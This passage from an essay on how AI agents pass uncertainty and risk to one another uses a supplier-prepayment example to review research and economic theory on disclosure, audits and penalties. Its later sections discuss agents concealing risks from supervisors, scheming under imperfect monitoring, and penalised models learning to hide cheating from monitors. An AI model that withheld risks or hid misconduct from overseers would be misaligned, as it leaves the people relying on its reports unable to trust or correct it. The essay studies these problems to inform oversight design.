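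Doubt about one agent's output should sometimes reduce doubt about the next agent's. Suppose the analyst agent changes the research agent's date from October to November. If the research agent was right, the change introduced an error, and if it was wrong, the change probably fixed one. The less reliable the research agent is, the more likely the change is to be an improvement. But in the noisy-OR model with α at 0.2, raising the research agent's risk from 10% to 60% raises the analyst agent's risk from 6.9% to 16.4%.

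Ganguly and colleagues' alternative, IE-Prop, learns two effects for each exchange between agents. One applies if the sender was right (δ⁰) and the other if it was wrong (δ¹), and either can be positive or negative. The method weights them by the sender's risk *r*ₛ and adds the result to the receiver's own log-odds of error, *b*:

log-odds of error = *b* + (1 − *r*ₛ)δ⁰ + *r*ₛδ¹

With several senders, it adds one such term for each. Suppose the analyst agent's own risk of error is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and that changing the date triples those odds if the research agent was right and divides them by five if it was wrong. If the research agent is wrong 10% of the time, the odds multiplier is 3^0.9 × (1/5)^0.1 = 2.29, and the analyst agent's risk rises to 10.7%. If the research agent is wrong 60% of the time, the multiplier is 0.59 and the risk falls to 3.0%.

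Mixing the effects this way is an approximation. Working out the risk in each case and then averaging gives 12.4% and 6.1%, so the approximation gets the direction right, but its second figure is off by half. It saves a lot of computation when an agent has many senders, but little when it has only one.

IE-Prop's AUROC was about 0.05 higher on average than that of a predictor that used only the receiver's side of the exchange. On the mathematics and medical questions, IE-Prop outperformed PropUQ-MAS in 33 of 36 comparisons using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but in only nine of 18 using the 4-billion-parameter model. When Ganguly and colleagues trained IE-Prop on two sets of questions and tested it on a third, seven of the nine differences from PropUQ-MAS were too small to distinguish from chance.

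It also needs training runs with each agent's answer marked right or wrong, and it can score an exchange only after the receiver has responded, so it is better suited to choosing which finished runs to repeat or review. The two learned effects aren't reliable explanations either. In two of the three system designs, predictions improved when Ganguly and colleagues swapped the labels for right and wrong senders, though only slightly in one of the two. A negative effect therefore doesn't prove that an agent corrected a mistake.

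*UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) calculates one uncertainty score for a whole run instead of a risk for each message. It starts from the probability that a model assigned to its own text. When an agent revises its answer after reading those of other agents, UMAS updates the agent's confidence more if the others were confident. It then averages over all agents and rounds. This requires no extra model calls. In debates and similar systems running on GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, AUROC was on average 10.5 percentage points higher than with the best existing method. About two-thirds of that gain came from simple averaging over the run, without the adjustment for other agents' confidence. Li and colleagues call the adjustment "not a truth detector", and it would treat a confidently wrong agent as credible. The purchasing agent also can't tell from a single score which handoff to check.

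### Keeping the alternatives open

A risk figure can prompt an agent to check a filing date, but it doesn't include the other date that the research agent considered. A written explanation can include that date, but every later agent then has to read the extra text. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep the alternatives without adding text. Agents pass on a list of candidate answers, each with a weight and some of the model's internal state. When new evidence arrives, a small trained component adjusts the weights.

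The simplest form of the adjustment is a weighted average. Suppose the research agent passes on two possible dates, 3 November with a weight of 0.7 and 3 October with 0.3, and a new document on its own would give them weights of 0.2 and 0.8. If LProp gives the two sources equal weight, the results are 0.45 and 0.55, which makes 3 October the better answer. An agent that received only "3 November, 70%" would have a measure of doubt about that date but no alternative to check against the document.

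Shi and colleagues tested LProp with Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B on yes-or-no, mathematics and multi-step questions, in eight combinations. LProp gave the most accurate answers and had the highest AUROC in all eight, and it used the fewest tokens on average while running. On one set of yes-or-no questions, Qwen3-8B scored 0.831 with LProp and 0.787 with the best of four rival methods. But the token count excludes training the component, and LProp needs access to internal states. Its list of candidates is also fixed at the start, so it can reserve some weight for "none of these" but can't add a date that the research agent never considered.

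An agent unsure which of two dates is correct could list both in a typed field, with the weight it gives each. This would take only a few tokens and work with any model. Passing internal states is more attractive when there are many alternatives or when they are hard to put into words.

### A disclosure record for the supplier

The record below is what the analyst agent could send to the purchasing agent. It assumes that the accounts were due on 31 October.

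| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The supplier will fail to deliver this order |
| Chance that the claim is true | 17.2% |
| Decision it serves | Whether to prepay; the limit is 16.7% |
| Advice | Do not prepay |
| Prior | 5%, from records of past suppliers; doesn't include the filing date |
| Evidence | Accounts filed late, on 3 November; likelihood ratio 4 |
| Evidence root | Public register, filing no. 20481, read on 2 December |
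| Source status | One primary source, repeated by a credit bureau and the trade press; counted once |
| Confidence in the date | 99%, the share of past filing dates that the research agent read correctly |
| Alternative | Filed on 3 October, on time |
| Chance of failure under each date | 17.4% if 3 November, 1.3% if 3 October |
| What would reverse the advice | Confidence in the date of 95% or less; a prior of 4.7% or less; a bank guarantee for half the sum |
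| Not checked | Court records |
| Whose estimate | Date: research agent. Probability: analyst agent. Both run on model A, version 3 |
| Who acts on it | Purchasing agent |
| Where it is kept | In the message, with a copy in the audit log |

A program can reject the message if the evidence root is missing or the numbers are inconsistent. The purchasing agent can act on the first four rows. The remaining rows show that the advice depends on the date, so one more check of it might be worthwhile. If the check shows the supplier filed on 3 October, the purchasing agent can switch to the 1.3% figure without going back to the analyst agent, and prepaying then gains about 18,400 euros on average.

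## Why visibility might stop agents from passing on risk unnoticed

The research agent may have a reason to leave the late accounts out of its report. Suppose an outside firm runs the research agent and earns a fee for each supplier the purchasing agent approves. The purchasing agent refuses to prepay if the report includes the late accounts, so the firm gets its fee only if the report omits them. If the supplier then fails, the company bears the whole loss of 100,000 euros. An agent the company built itself can have the same bias if its developers counted every approval as a success in training.

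Risk offloading means making another party bear a possible loss. This is often fair, as when an insurer knowingly takes on a risk and charges for it. It is unnoticed when the party that bears the loss doesn't know of the risk. In the supplier example, this can happen in three ways:

- The research agent reads the late filing date and leaves it out.
- The research agent never opens the register, because a bad entry would cost it the fee.
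- The research agent reports the date, but a later summary or message format drops it.

Rewards and penalties can discourage an agent from hiding a risk or from avoiding the search for one. They do little about accidental loss, which better formats and labels have to prevent. The purchasing agent can't tell these cases apart, because in each one it receives a report with no filing date. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to agents, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) make the more general point that opaque delegation makes it hard to distinguish incompetence from malice.

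### The argument for deterrence

The argument that visibility deters agents from hiding or ignoring risks draws on economics and on recent work about delegation. It needs five things to be true:

1. The record contains the risk, or an obvious gap where the filing date should be.
2. Another agent or an auditor looks at the record.
3. They can trace the omission to the research agent.
4. The research agent, or the firm behind it, loses by the omission.
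5. The research agent or the firm expects this before the report goes out.

If any of these fails, the research agent may still do best by keeping quiet.

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) explain why an agent might hide things. In economics, a principal is someone who delegates a task to an agent that knows more about it and may want something different. A supervising AI agent is in this position because it can't see most of what its subagents read or how they reasoned. Rauba and colleagues conclude that if a subagent has goals that conflict with its supervisor's, has private information and knows it is being overseen, "scheming is a rational response to imperfect monitoring".

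Moral hazard arises when the principal can't observe what an agent does after getting the job, such as whether it opened the register. Adverse selection arises when the principal can't tell what kind of agent it is choosing. For example, a research agent might report every late filing during a trial period, then start hiding them once the company relies on it. Its trial record would then be a poor guide to its later reports.

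*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* is a position paper with no experiments, and the evidence it cites for conflicting goals comes mostly from models that deceived people in simulations. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but expect this to change as agents act for different users and organisations. In the supplier example, the fee is enough to create a conflict even if the model has no goals of its own.

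### When silence counts as bad news

The purchasing agent might not need an auditor if it assumed the worst whenever a report left something out. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that this kind of suspicion can lead to full disclosure. Their result applies to verifiable claims, where agents can withhold information but can't lie, according to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*.

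CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) briefly explains the reasoning, which economists call "unravelling". Suppose four kinds of supplier are equally common, with failure chances of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and research agents earn more the safer their supplier looks. If every agent kept quiet, the analyst agent would assume the average risk of 9%, so agents with a 1% or 5% supplier would do better to show their evidence. The average for the remaining suppliers would then be 15%, so agents with a 10% supplier would show theirs too. Only agents with a 20% supplier would still keep quiet, and the analyst agent could infer the risk from their silence.

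This may not happen if the research agent earns a flat fee for each approval. The purchasing agent prepays at the general failure rate of 5%, so a research agent whose supplier filed on time gets its fee without attaching the date. If nobody attaches dates, a missing date isn't a bad sign, and the 23% of suppliers that filed late are approved with the rest.

The company can prevent this by refusing to prepay any supplier without a filing date. The research agent then earns its fee on the 77% of suppliers that filed on time and gains nothing by hiding the other dates. The rule also gives the agent a reason to open the register, because an agent that doesn't look earns nothing. Without the rule, that agent would earn a fee on every supplier, while one that looked and reported honestly would give up 23% of its fees.

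A strict rule is harder to justify when the research agent sometimes has no date to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it wouldn't affect their firms' future earnings. One answer is that outsiders don't know whether a silent manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has nothing to report.

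For example, suppose the research agent finds the filing date for 90% of suppliers, whatever their record, and reports only the dates that were on time. Out of 1,000 reports, 307 have no date, 100 because the agent found none and 207 because it hid a late one. About 41 of those 307 suppliers (13.4%) will fail, so the purchasing agent would still be right to prepay, given what it knows. A missing date justifies refusal only if the research agent finds the date for more than 98.6% of suppliers, and the purchasing agent knows this.

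The company can prevent this concealment by making the search verifiable. If the software that runs the agent's tools logs each register query and its result, the agent can't find a late date and then claim it didn't. The company can also check the log to see whether the agent opened the register at all.

Even then, someone has to be suspicious of gaps, and people often aren't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender could show or withhold private information. Senders showed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, so the consequences of hiding bad news were often mild. On average, senders correctly predicted what receivers would do, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions.

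A receiver that doesn't suspect a gap can lose much more. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Deng and Li, 2026) models an agent that shows a client only some of the ways it could do a job. The client believes the list is complete and offers the contract that looks best. If the client can't verify costs, the agent can take the entire gain. For instance, if a job is worth 100 euros to the client and costs the agent 20, the agent can claim that it costs 100 and keep the extra 80. If the client can verify costs, the agent can still get at least 1/e (about 37%) of the possible gain, and the client may be left with almost nothing.

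### When nobody can check the claim

The purchasing agent can compare a filing number with the register, but it has no such check for "no other concerns". Economists call a free and unverifiable statement "cheap talk". Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can carry some information, but less as the interests of the two sides diverge. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in one of the proofs but confirmed the theorem.)

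Suppose the research agent knows a supplier's risk score, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The analyst agent wants to estimate it correctly, and the research agent wants the estimate to be 10 points too low. If the analyst agent believed every score it received, the research agent would take 10 points off. If the analyst agent added 10 points back, the research agent would take off 20, and so on. Exact scores are therefore useless, but a rougher message can survive:

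- "Below 70" leads the analyst agent to assume 35, the middle of that range.
- "Above 70" leads it to assume 85.

The analyst agent assumes a score of either 85 or 35, depending on the research agent's message. A research agent with a score of exactly 70 prefers an estimate of 60, which is 25 points from both, so either message suits it equally. With a higher score it prefers 85, and with a lower score 35, so it has no reason to lie about which side of 70 its score is on.

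The further apart the two agents' wishes are, the fewer grades are possible. If the research agent wants the estimate to be 1 point too low, there can be up to seven grades. At 5 points there can be up to three, and at 25 points only one, so the message carries no information.

*Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, covers two extremes. The sender can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but its messages are effectively meaningless if one side's gain is the other's loss. A research agent that earns a fee for each approval is close to the second extreme, because it wants approval whatever the score is. If entering "no concerns" in a typed field is enough to get approval, the agent will enter it for every supplier.

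Making a statement visible does little if nobody can ever check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats verifiable evidence and cheap talk as the two ends of a continuum. A statement that an auditor might check later lies between them, because the agent can lie but may be penalized for it.

### Who pays for an omission

Tomašev and colleagues would use the chain of contracts to decide who pays for a loss. Suppose the company hires a firm to run the analyst agent, and that firm hires the research firm. If the company loses money because of a hidden filing date, it claims against the analyst firm. The analyst firm can't avoid liability by blaming its subcontractor, but can in turn claim against the research firm.

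In a long chain, the company can't reasonably check every agent, and Tomašev and colleagues warn of an "accountability vacuum". They propose "liability firebreaks", which are points fixed by contract. At each one, an agent must either accept full liability for everything the agents below it do, which in effect insures the user, or stop and ask the person in charge for renewed authority.

In the supplier example, a firebreak would give whoever is liable a reason to check the supplier's risk. If the analyst firm is liable for the 100,000 euro loss, it can expect to pay an average of 5,000 euros per typical supplier and about 17,400 euros per supplier that filed late. It would want to see the filing date before accepting the job, or at least before setting its price.

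But the liability stops at the analyst firm, so the research firm bears the loss only if the analyst firm can trace the omission and recover the money. A small firm that relies on fees may not have 100,000 euros. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents put down a deposit before they start, which they can lose in a dispute. They also discuss reputation scores, but note that an agent could inflate its score by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks.

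Stopping to ask a person can also fail. A credit manager who sees only "established supplier, no defaults on record" might approve the payment and take the blame for a risk they had no chance to spot. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. Their framework is a proposal that they have not tested.

A company that investigated only when suppliers failed would miss most of the late filing dates that the agent left out, because about 83% of suppliers that file late still deliver. Of the 50 suppliers in a thousand that fail, ten filed on time, so a research firm that had to pay for every failure would sometimes pay even though its report was honest and complete. Penalising the firm for what the agent found and left out is fairer and probably a better deterrent.

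Compensation can even lead to less disclosure. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, models a seller who may have an estimate of an asset's value and can withhold it from the buyer. If an investigator later discovers that the seller withheld an estimate, the seller pays the buyer damages in proportion to the overpayment. Under a wide range of conditions, raising the damages or the chance of detection makes the seller disclose less often. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset when the seller discloses nothing, so withholding becomes more profitable.

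The effect is moderate. If half of all sellers have an estimate, Dye's equations imply that they withhold 39% of those estimates when there are no damages and 44% when the expected damages are half of the overpayment. The result holds only while the expected damages are smaller than the overpayment, so it is mainly a warning about weak penalties. It also depends on the buyer receiving the damages, since a fine paid to someone else wouldn't make the buyer any less wary.

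The company might respond to compensation in much the same way. If it expected to recover half of any loss from a failed supplier, prepaying would be worthwhile up to a 28.6% chance of failure instead of 16.7%. It would then prepay even if it saw the late accounts, so it would have little reason to insist on seeing them.

### Whether the threat changes behaviour

Deterrence works only on someone who expects to be worse off. Rauba and colleagues consider the objection that language models aren't the rational actors of economic theory. They reply that developers train these agents to optimise an objective, so it is more natural to assume rationality of them than of people. This reply is only partly convincing, because an agent that learned to win approvals may never have met a penalty in training, and a contract clause can't influence an agent that hasn't read it. But the firm that runs the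 agent can read the contract and change the agent's instructions, so deterrence may only require the firm to foresee the loss.

People don't always respond to disclosure as its supporters hope. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had advisers help other people estimate the value of a jar of coins. The estimators earned more for accurate estimates, but advisers with a conflict of interest earned more when the estimates were high. These advisers gave more biased advice when the estimators knew about the conflict, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the added bias.

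Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel justified in giving worse advice because the listener has been warned. The first could also apply to an AI agent, since it requires only an incentive and some foresight. It is less clear that the second could apply.

In a doctoral dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain adds that people may deliberately avoid situations in which they would have to disclose something. If a research agent has to report every filing date it reads, it might read fewer of them, so a duty to report needs to come with a duty to search.

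The finding about advisers has held up in at least one direct replication. In 2019, Sunita Sah repeated an experiment from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) in which advisers recommended house prices. The advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest, and there was again little or no sign that the people they advised discounted the advice more.

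Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and norms can reduce the harm in the laboratory. They doubt that these results carry over to fields such as medicine, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain led the original study, so he has a stake in this dispute. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports that, in one experiment, concern for reputation restrained self-serving advice only when advisers did not disclose their conflict. This is a problem for the deterrence argument, which depends on disclosure and reputation working together.

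However, the advisers in these experiments disclosed a motive and kept the evidence to themselves. In the supplier example, this would be like disclosing only that the research firm earns a fee for each approval. The purchasing agent would have a reason to be careful, but it still wouldn't have any information about the late accounts or how far to adjust its estimate. If the record contains the filing number, the purchasing agent can look up the date and doesn't have to guess how biased the research firm is. The experiments are therefore a good reason not to rely on conflict-of-interest labels, but a much weaker argument against disclosing the evidence itself.

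Evidence from the mortgage market suggests that people may look less carefully for risks they can pass on. Before the financial crisis of 2008, many American lenders sold their loans to investors, who bore the losses if borrowers defaulted. In 2010, Benjamin Keys and three other economists compared loans to borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620. Loans just above 620 were easier to sell, and they defaulted about 10 to 25% more often even though the borrowers had slightly better scores. The economists concluded that lenders had screened borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loan.

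Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman disputed this in 2014. They argued that lenders used 620 as a cutoff because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big government-sponsored mortgage buyers, instructed them in guidelines to examine applicants below it more closely. Defaults would then jump at 620 whether or not a lender planned to sell the loan, and Bubb and Kaufman found that data on individual loans fitted this explanation better. If they are right, the jump isn't evidence that selling loans made lenders careless, though selling may still have had that effect elsewhere.

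A company can run a more controlled test on its agents than anyone could on lenders. It can have the same research agent assess the same suppliers, reward it for each approval in half of the trials and for accuracy in the other half, and count how often it opens the register under each reward.

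## Setting audits and penalties so that hiding a risk does not pay

Suppose the research firm earns a fee of 1,000 euros for each approved supplier. It earns nothing if its agent reports late accounts. If the agent leaves them out, the firm earns the fee, but if an auditor discovers the omission, the firm loses the fee and pays a penalty of 2,000 euros.

Let *V* be the gain from a false report, *L* the penalty and *p* the probability of detection. A false report earns, on average,

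(1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × *L* = *V* − *p* × (*V* + *L*)

An honest report earns 0, so lying doesn't pay if

*p* ≥ *V* / (*V* + *L*)

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) uses this condition, with an extra term for any difference in the cost of producing the two reports. For the research firm, the chance of detection has to be at least 1,000/3,000, or one third. If an audit finds a hidden risk only 80% of the time, the company has to audit about 42% of reports.

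| Penalty (euros) | Detection needed | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| 2,000 | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 4,000 | 20% | 25% |
| 9,000 | 10% | 12.5% |

The formula doesn't include the 100,000 euros the company could lose, because the firm compares only its own gain and penalty. To set the audit rate, the company therefore has to know what the firm gains by hiding a risk.

If the company investigated only after a supplier failed, the chance of detection would be at most 13.9% (80% of 17.4%), and the penalty would have to be about 6,200 euros.

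Reporting costs and false alarms both increase the auditing needed. If documenting the late accounts costs the firm 300 euros more than leaving them out, the probability of detection has to reach 1,300/3,000, or 43.3%. (Bańka and Chudziak's printed inequality reverses the two cost terms and would give 23.3%, but the correct version follows from their own payoffs.) If audits wrongly accuse 5% of the honest reports they cover, honesty becomes less attractive, and the audit rate has to rise from 41.7% to 43.5%.

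The less likely deception is to be detected, the larger the penalty needs to be. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) trains agents with a penalty for deception and recommends making it larger than the largest possible task reward. That is enough if the monitor catches every deception. If it catches one in three and the agent keeps its task reward even when caught, the penalty has to be more than three times the reward.

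### Better hiding places

Suppose the research agent now has two ways to hide the late accounts instead of one. It can look up the date in the register and leave it out, which an audit finds 80% of the time because the tool log shows the lookup. Or it can read the date on a website that the log doesn't cover and leave it out, which an audit finds only 20% of the time.

At the audit rate of 41.7%, the first method no longer pays, but the second still earns 750 euros on average. It would earn 400 euros even if the company audited every report. If the company instead kept the original audit rate and raised the penalty to 9,000 euros, the second method would still earn about 170 euros.

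In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) analyses this problem in training, where a developer penalises each instance of cheating that a monitor detects. In his mathematical model, the penalty replaces open cheating with concealed cheating if the loss from concealment is smaller than the penalty it avoids and concealed cheating still yields a higher net reward than honest work. A larger penalty increases the advantage of concealed over open cheating. It can eliminate concealed cheating only if the monitor flags that cheating more often than it flags honest work, and in one of his examples this takes a penalty of more than 8.7 times the reward.

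This result is theoretical, but Hochberg cites an experiment consistent with it. Researchers penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, the reasoning model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent.

He finds two remedies that don't always favour concealment: removing the reward for cheating, and paying for honest reports that a task can't be done. The company could pay a flat fee for every complete report, which would reduce *V* to zero, or it could keep the approval fee and pay 500 euros for each documented risk. The second option lowers the required detection probability to 500/3,000, or 16.7%, and the required audit rate to 20.8%. The company would have to check the reported risks too, since an agent could invent a late filing to collect the 500 euros, but it could do this with a single look at the register.

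### The auditor's own incentives

Setting a huge penalty and auditing hardly anyone, the cheap solution the table above suggests, may not work because a small firm may be unable to pay the penalty or the auditor may stop auditing.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from Gary Becker's 1968 economic theory of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. It adds an auditor that also responds to rewards. Suppose an audit costs the auditor 50 euros, a catch earns it 500, and, for simplicity, audits always find what is hidden. If 10% of reports hide a risk, ten audits cost 500 euros and catch one on average, so the auditor breaks even. If fewer reports hide risks, auditing loses money and the auditor stops, and agents can then gain from hiding risks again.

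The balance point is therefore 90% honesty, whatever the penalty. Raising the penalty from 2,000 to 9,000 euros only lowers the audit rate at which the firm is indifferent, from 33.3% to 10%. To get more honesty, the company has to make catches more valuable or audits cheaper. If each catch is worth 1,000 euros, the balance point rises to 95%.

Agarwal and colleagues also show that training doesn't settle at this balance, so they use a program that keeps adjusting both agents' rewards. With a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the program reduced false answers to programming problems by as much as 52%. A company that runs its own audits can take a simpler approach by fixing the audit rate in advance and having software pick the reports at random, so that auditing doesn't decrease when the agents behave well.

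### The Trader and the Risk Manager

Bańka and Chudziak tested audits on two agents running on GPT-4.1. A Trader proposes a financial position, and a Risk Manager accepts or rejects it. Only the Trader knows whether the position is a hedge or a speculation and how risky it is. About half of the proposals were borderline, meaning they complied with the rules but came within 8% of the limits.

In one condition, the Trader sent only the proposal. In the other, it added a short text and up to four checkable claims about its intent, its confidence, whether the risk was within the limit, and whether the exposure to price changes was bounded. The Risk Manager audited with a set probability and compared the claims with the truth. Each setting had 1,000 episodes.

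With the claims, the Risk Manager approved more than 96% of the borderline proposals at every audit rate. Without them, it approved about 9% when there were no audits and none when it audited everything. The joint payoff of the two agents, after the costs of writing and auditing, followed the same pattern:

| Audit rate | With claims | Without claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 1.61 | 0.13 |
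| 100% | 1.54 | −0.07 |

Much of this gap follows from a rule that Bańka and Chudziak built in. The Risk Manager had to reject any unclear proposal that came without checkable claims, unless its figures were comfortably within the limits, so claims were bound to help. The rule is reasonable, much like refusing to prepay any supplier without a filing date, and the experiment shows that it needn't block good proposals if agents have a format for making their case. The experiment had no condition with free text alone, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the format and how much from the extra information.

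### Whether the audits deterred anyone

Bańka and Chudziak go further and credit the audits with deterring deception. They varied the Trader's gain and penalty at an audit rate of 30% and counted bad approvals, meaning accepted proposals that in fact broke the limits. Their own formula allows a check on the claim. Detection can't exceed 30% if only 30% of proposals face an audit, which gives these figures:

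| Setting | *V* | *L* | Detection needed | Average gain from a false report | Bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 33.3% | at least 0.1 | 0.2% |
| High temptation | 2 | 1 | 66.7% | at least 1.1 | 0.4% |
| Strict punishment | 1 | 4 | 20% | −0.5 if audits miss nothing | 0.0% |

In the first two settings, a Trader that cared only about its payoff should have lied whenever it had a bad proposal, but bad approvals stayed near zero. Audits blocking bad proposals can't explain this either, since at least 70% of proposals were never audited.

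Something else must have kept the rate down. GPT-4.1 may answer truthfully when a form asks a direct question, or it may not work out what it would gain by lying. If it fills in the claims truthfully, the Risk Manager can reject a bad proposal without any audit. The results without audits fit this explanation, because approvals were just as high as with them, and Bańka and Chudziak report bad approvals below 1% at every audit rate they tested in the baseline setting. They do say that deception was higher without audits under high temptation, but they compared the incentive settings only at the 30% audit rate.

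Another of their results points the same way. The rate of bad approvals was 0.6% when an audit checked one randomly chosen claim and 1.0% when it checked all four. They take this as evidence that the prospect of a spot check makes the Trader report all its claims more honestly. But no one-claim audit failed, so no Trader was penalized in those runs. The Trader might still have feared a penalty because of its instructions, but a Trader that was never going to lie would have produced the same numbers.

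(The zero is odd in itself. With all four claims checked, 26% of audits failed. If each failure lay in at least one particular claim and the Trader behaved the same way, checking one claim at random should have failed at least 6.5% of the time.)

The share of failed audits fell from 20% to 17% in the strict setting, which hints at deterrence. The change is small, and a failed audit doesn't always mean a lie, because an audit also fails if a claim truthfully shows a breach of the limits. The low rate of bad approvals is good news for anyone using checkable claims, but deterrence alone can't explain it.

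### Holmström's model of hidden effort

The Trader already knew the risk in its proposal. A research agent often has to use resources, at least computing time, to discover a risk, and it can save them by not looking.

The economist Bengt Holmström modelled this kind of problem in 1982. Several people work on something together, each chooses how much effort to put in, and nobody can observe the others' effort. They share what the team produces. Extra effort is worthwhile for the team if it adds more than it costs, but the person making the effort receives only a share α of what it adds. That person will make the effort only if

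α × value added to the team > own cost

Suppose checking the court records costs the research agent 300 euros and saves the group 1,000 euros on average. If four agents share the result equally, the research agent gets only 250 euros of the benefit, so it doesn't check. It would need a share above 30%, and four agents can't all have that. Holmström showed that when effort is hidden and a team divides up exactly what it produces, there is generally no way of sharing that gets everyone to make the right effort. The team needs something more, such as monitoring, penalties or an owner who keeps what is left over.

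The flat fee suggested above has the same problem. It removes the agent's reason to hide a risk but doesn't give it a reason to look for one. An audit that only searches for suppressed findings would not catch an agent that never opened the court records, because that agent has not suppressed anything.

### Paying to uncover a danger to someone else

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns Holmström's problem into a text game for language models, the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. Each agent chooses from several options with visible values, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can find out which one, and to do so it must pay and give up a small reward of its own. It can then post a warning, which the agent at risk sees before choosing. The team succeeds only if every agent picks the best safe option.

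The cleanest test fixes the other agent's behaviour by script, so that paying always leads to team success and not paying always leads to failure. Success is worth 1 to the two agents together, and the agent being tested receives a share α. Paying costs it *k* plus the 0.35 it would have earned from its own task. It therefore gains by paying only if

α > 0.35 + *k*

At *k* = 0.10, for example, a selfish agent should pay only if its share is above 45%. If its share is smaller, paying still makes the two agents better off together, since they gain 1 for a cost of 0.45.

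Malenfant varied the share and the cost and collected 3,015 decisions from each of five models. The table shows how often they paid:

| Model | All cases where paying lost money | Loss of 0.05 | Break-even | Gain of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3% | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2% | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% |
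| Fable 5 | 97.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched between not paying and paying close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013 and 0.024. Opus also switched near the predicted share, with an average error of 0.030, but it often paid when its share was far too small to justify paying. Muse and Fable paid more than half the time at every share and cost.

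The models that paid against their own interest hadn't miscalculated. When asked which action earned them more, all five were right at least 99.7% of the time. In their written explanations, Fable and sometimes Opus and Muse noted the loss and put the other agent's safety first. In one case, Fable refused to give up that safety "for a tiny private gain".

The formula for honest reporting may therefore be a good guide for some models and unnecessary for others. A company that uses Sol or Nemotron as its research agent should take the incentives seriously. But relying on Fable to pay would also be a mistake. In the full game, where the other agent makes its own choices, Fable paid in only 26.7% of cases when the cost was 0.10 and never when it was 0.40.

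Part of the difference may be that the return from paying in the full game depends on whether the other agent pays. At a cost of 0.10, each of two agents earns 0.55 if both pay and 0.35 if neither does. An agent that pays alone loses 0.10, while its partner earns 0.50. Paying is better only if the partner is more than 90% likely to pay too. In a group of ten, where everyone has to pay for the team to succeed, each of the others would have to be 98.8% likely to pay. Opus paid in 90% of cases in pairs but in only 14.7% in groups of ten, where Sol still paid in 96%.

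Rewarding the team's result can also teach agents to skip the check. Malenfant used a program to rewrite the models' instructions to raise their scores. Muse's team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of cases in which it paid for the check fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions told Muse to treat the option with the highest visible value as the unsafe one, which happened to be true in that version of the game. Success fell to 12.5% when he removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

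A research agent rewarded for good outcomes could learn a similar shortcut, such as approving every large supplier without checking the register. Malenfant got better results by rewarding a check only when it improved the outcome across versions of a case that looked identical but had different hidden dangers. Muse then paid for the information and succeeded every time, whichever pattern applied.

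### Named and anonymous warnings

The most direct test of visibility in this game compares warnings that show their author's name with anonymous ones. If being identifiable encourages agents to look out for others, they should pay for information more often when their names appear on the warnings.

Across thirteen open-weight models, with 45 matched pairs of episodes each, the rate of paying was 0.17 percentage points lower with names, which is indistinguishable from no change. Team success was 2.6 points lower, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for testing several outcomes.

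Ten of the thirteen models never achieved team success in either condition, so they couldn't have shown any harm from names on that measure. In the other three, success was 19.3% with anonymous warnings and 8.1% with named ones, while the rate of paying was nearly the same (43.7% and 42.6%). Success fell by 22 percentage points for OLMo3.1-32B and 16 for Qwen3-4B, but rose by 4 for SmolLM3-3B. None of these differences was significant in the corrected tests either. Malenfant adds that three repetitions per model are too few to establish that names make no difference.

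The design also gave names little chance to matter. The comparison used pairs of agents, so an agent could work out who had written a warning about its case even with the name removed. An agent that kept quiet also faced no penalty, lost no reputation and never met its partner again, whereas the case for deterrence set out earlier requires an agent to lose something by an omission. The result is a reason to doubt that names work by themselves, at least in small models, but it leaves open whether they work together with penalties.

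### What a decisive experiment would vary

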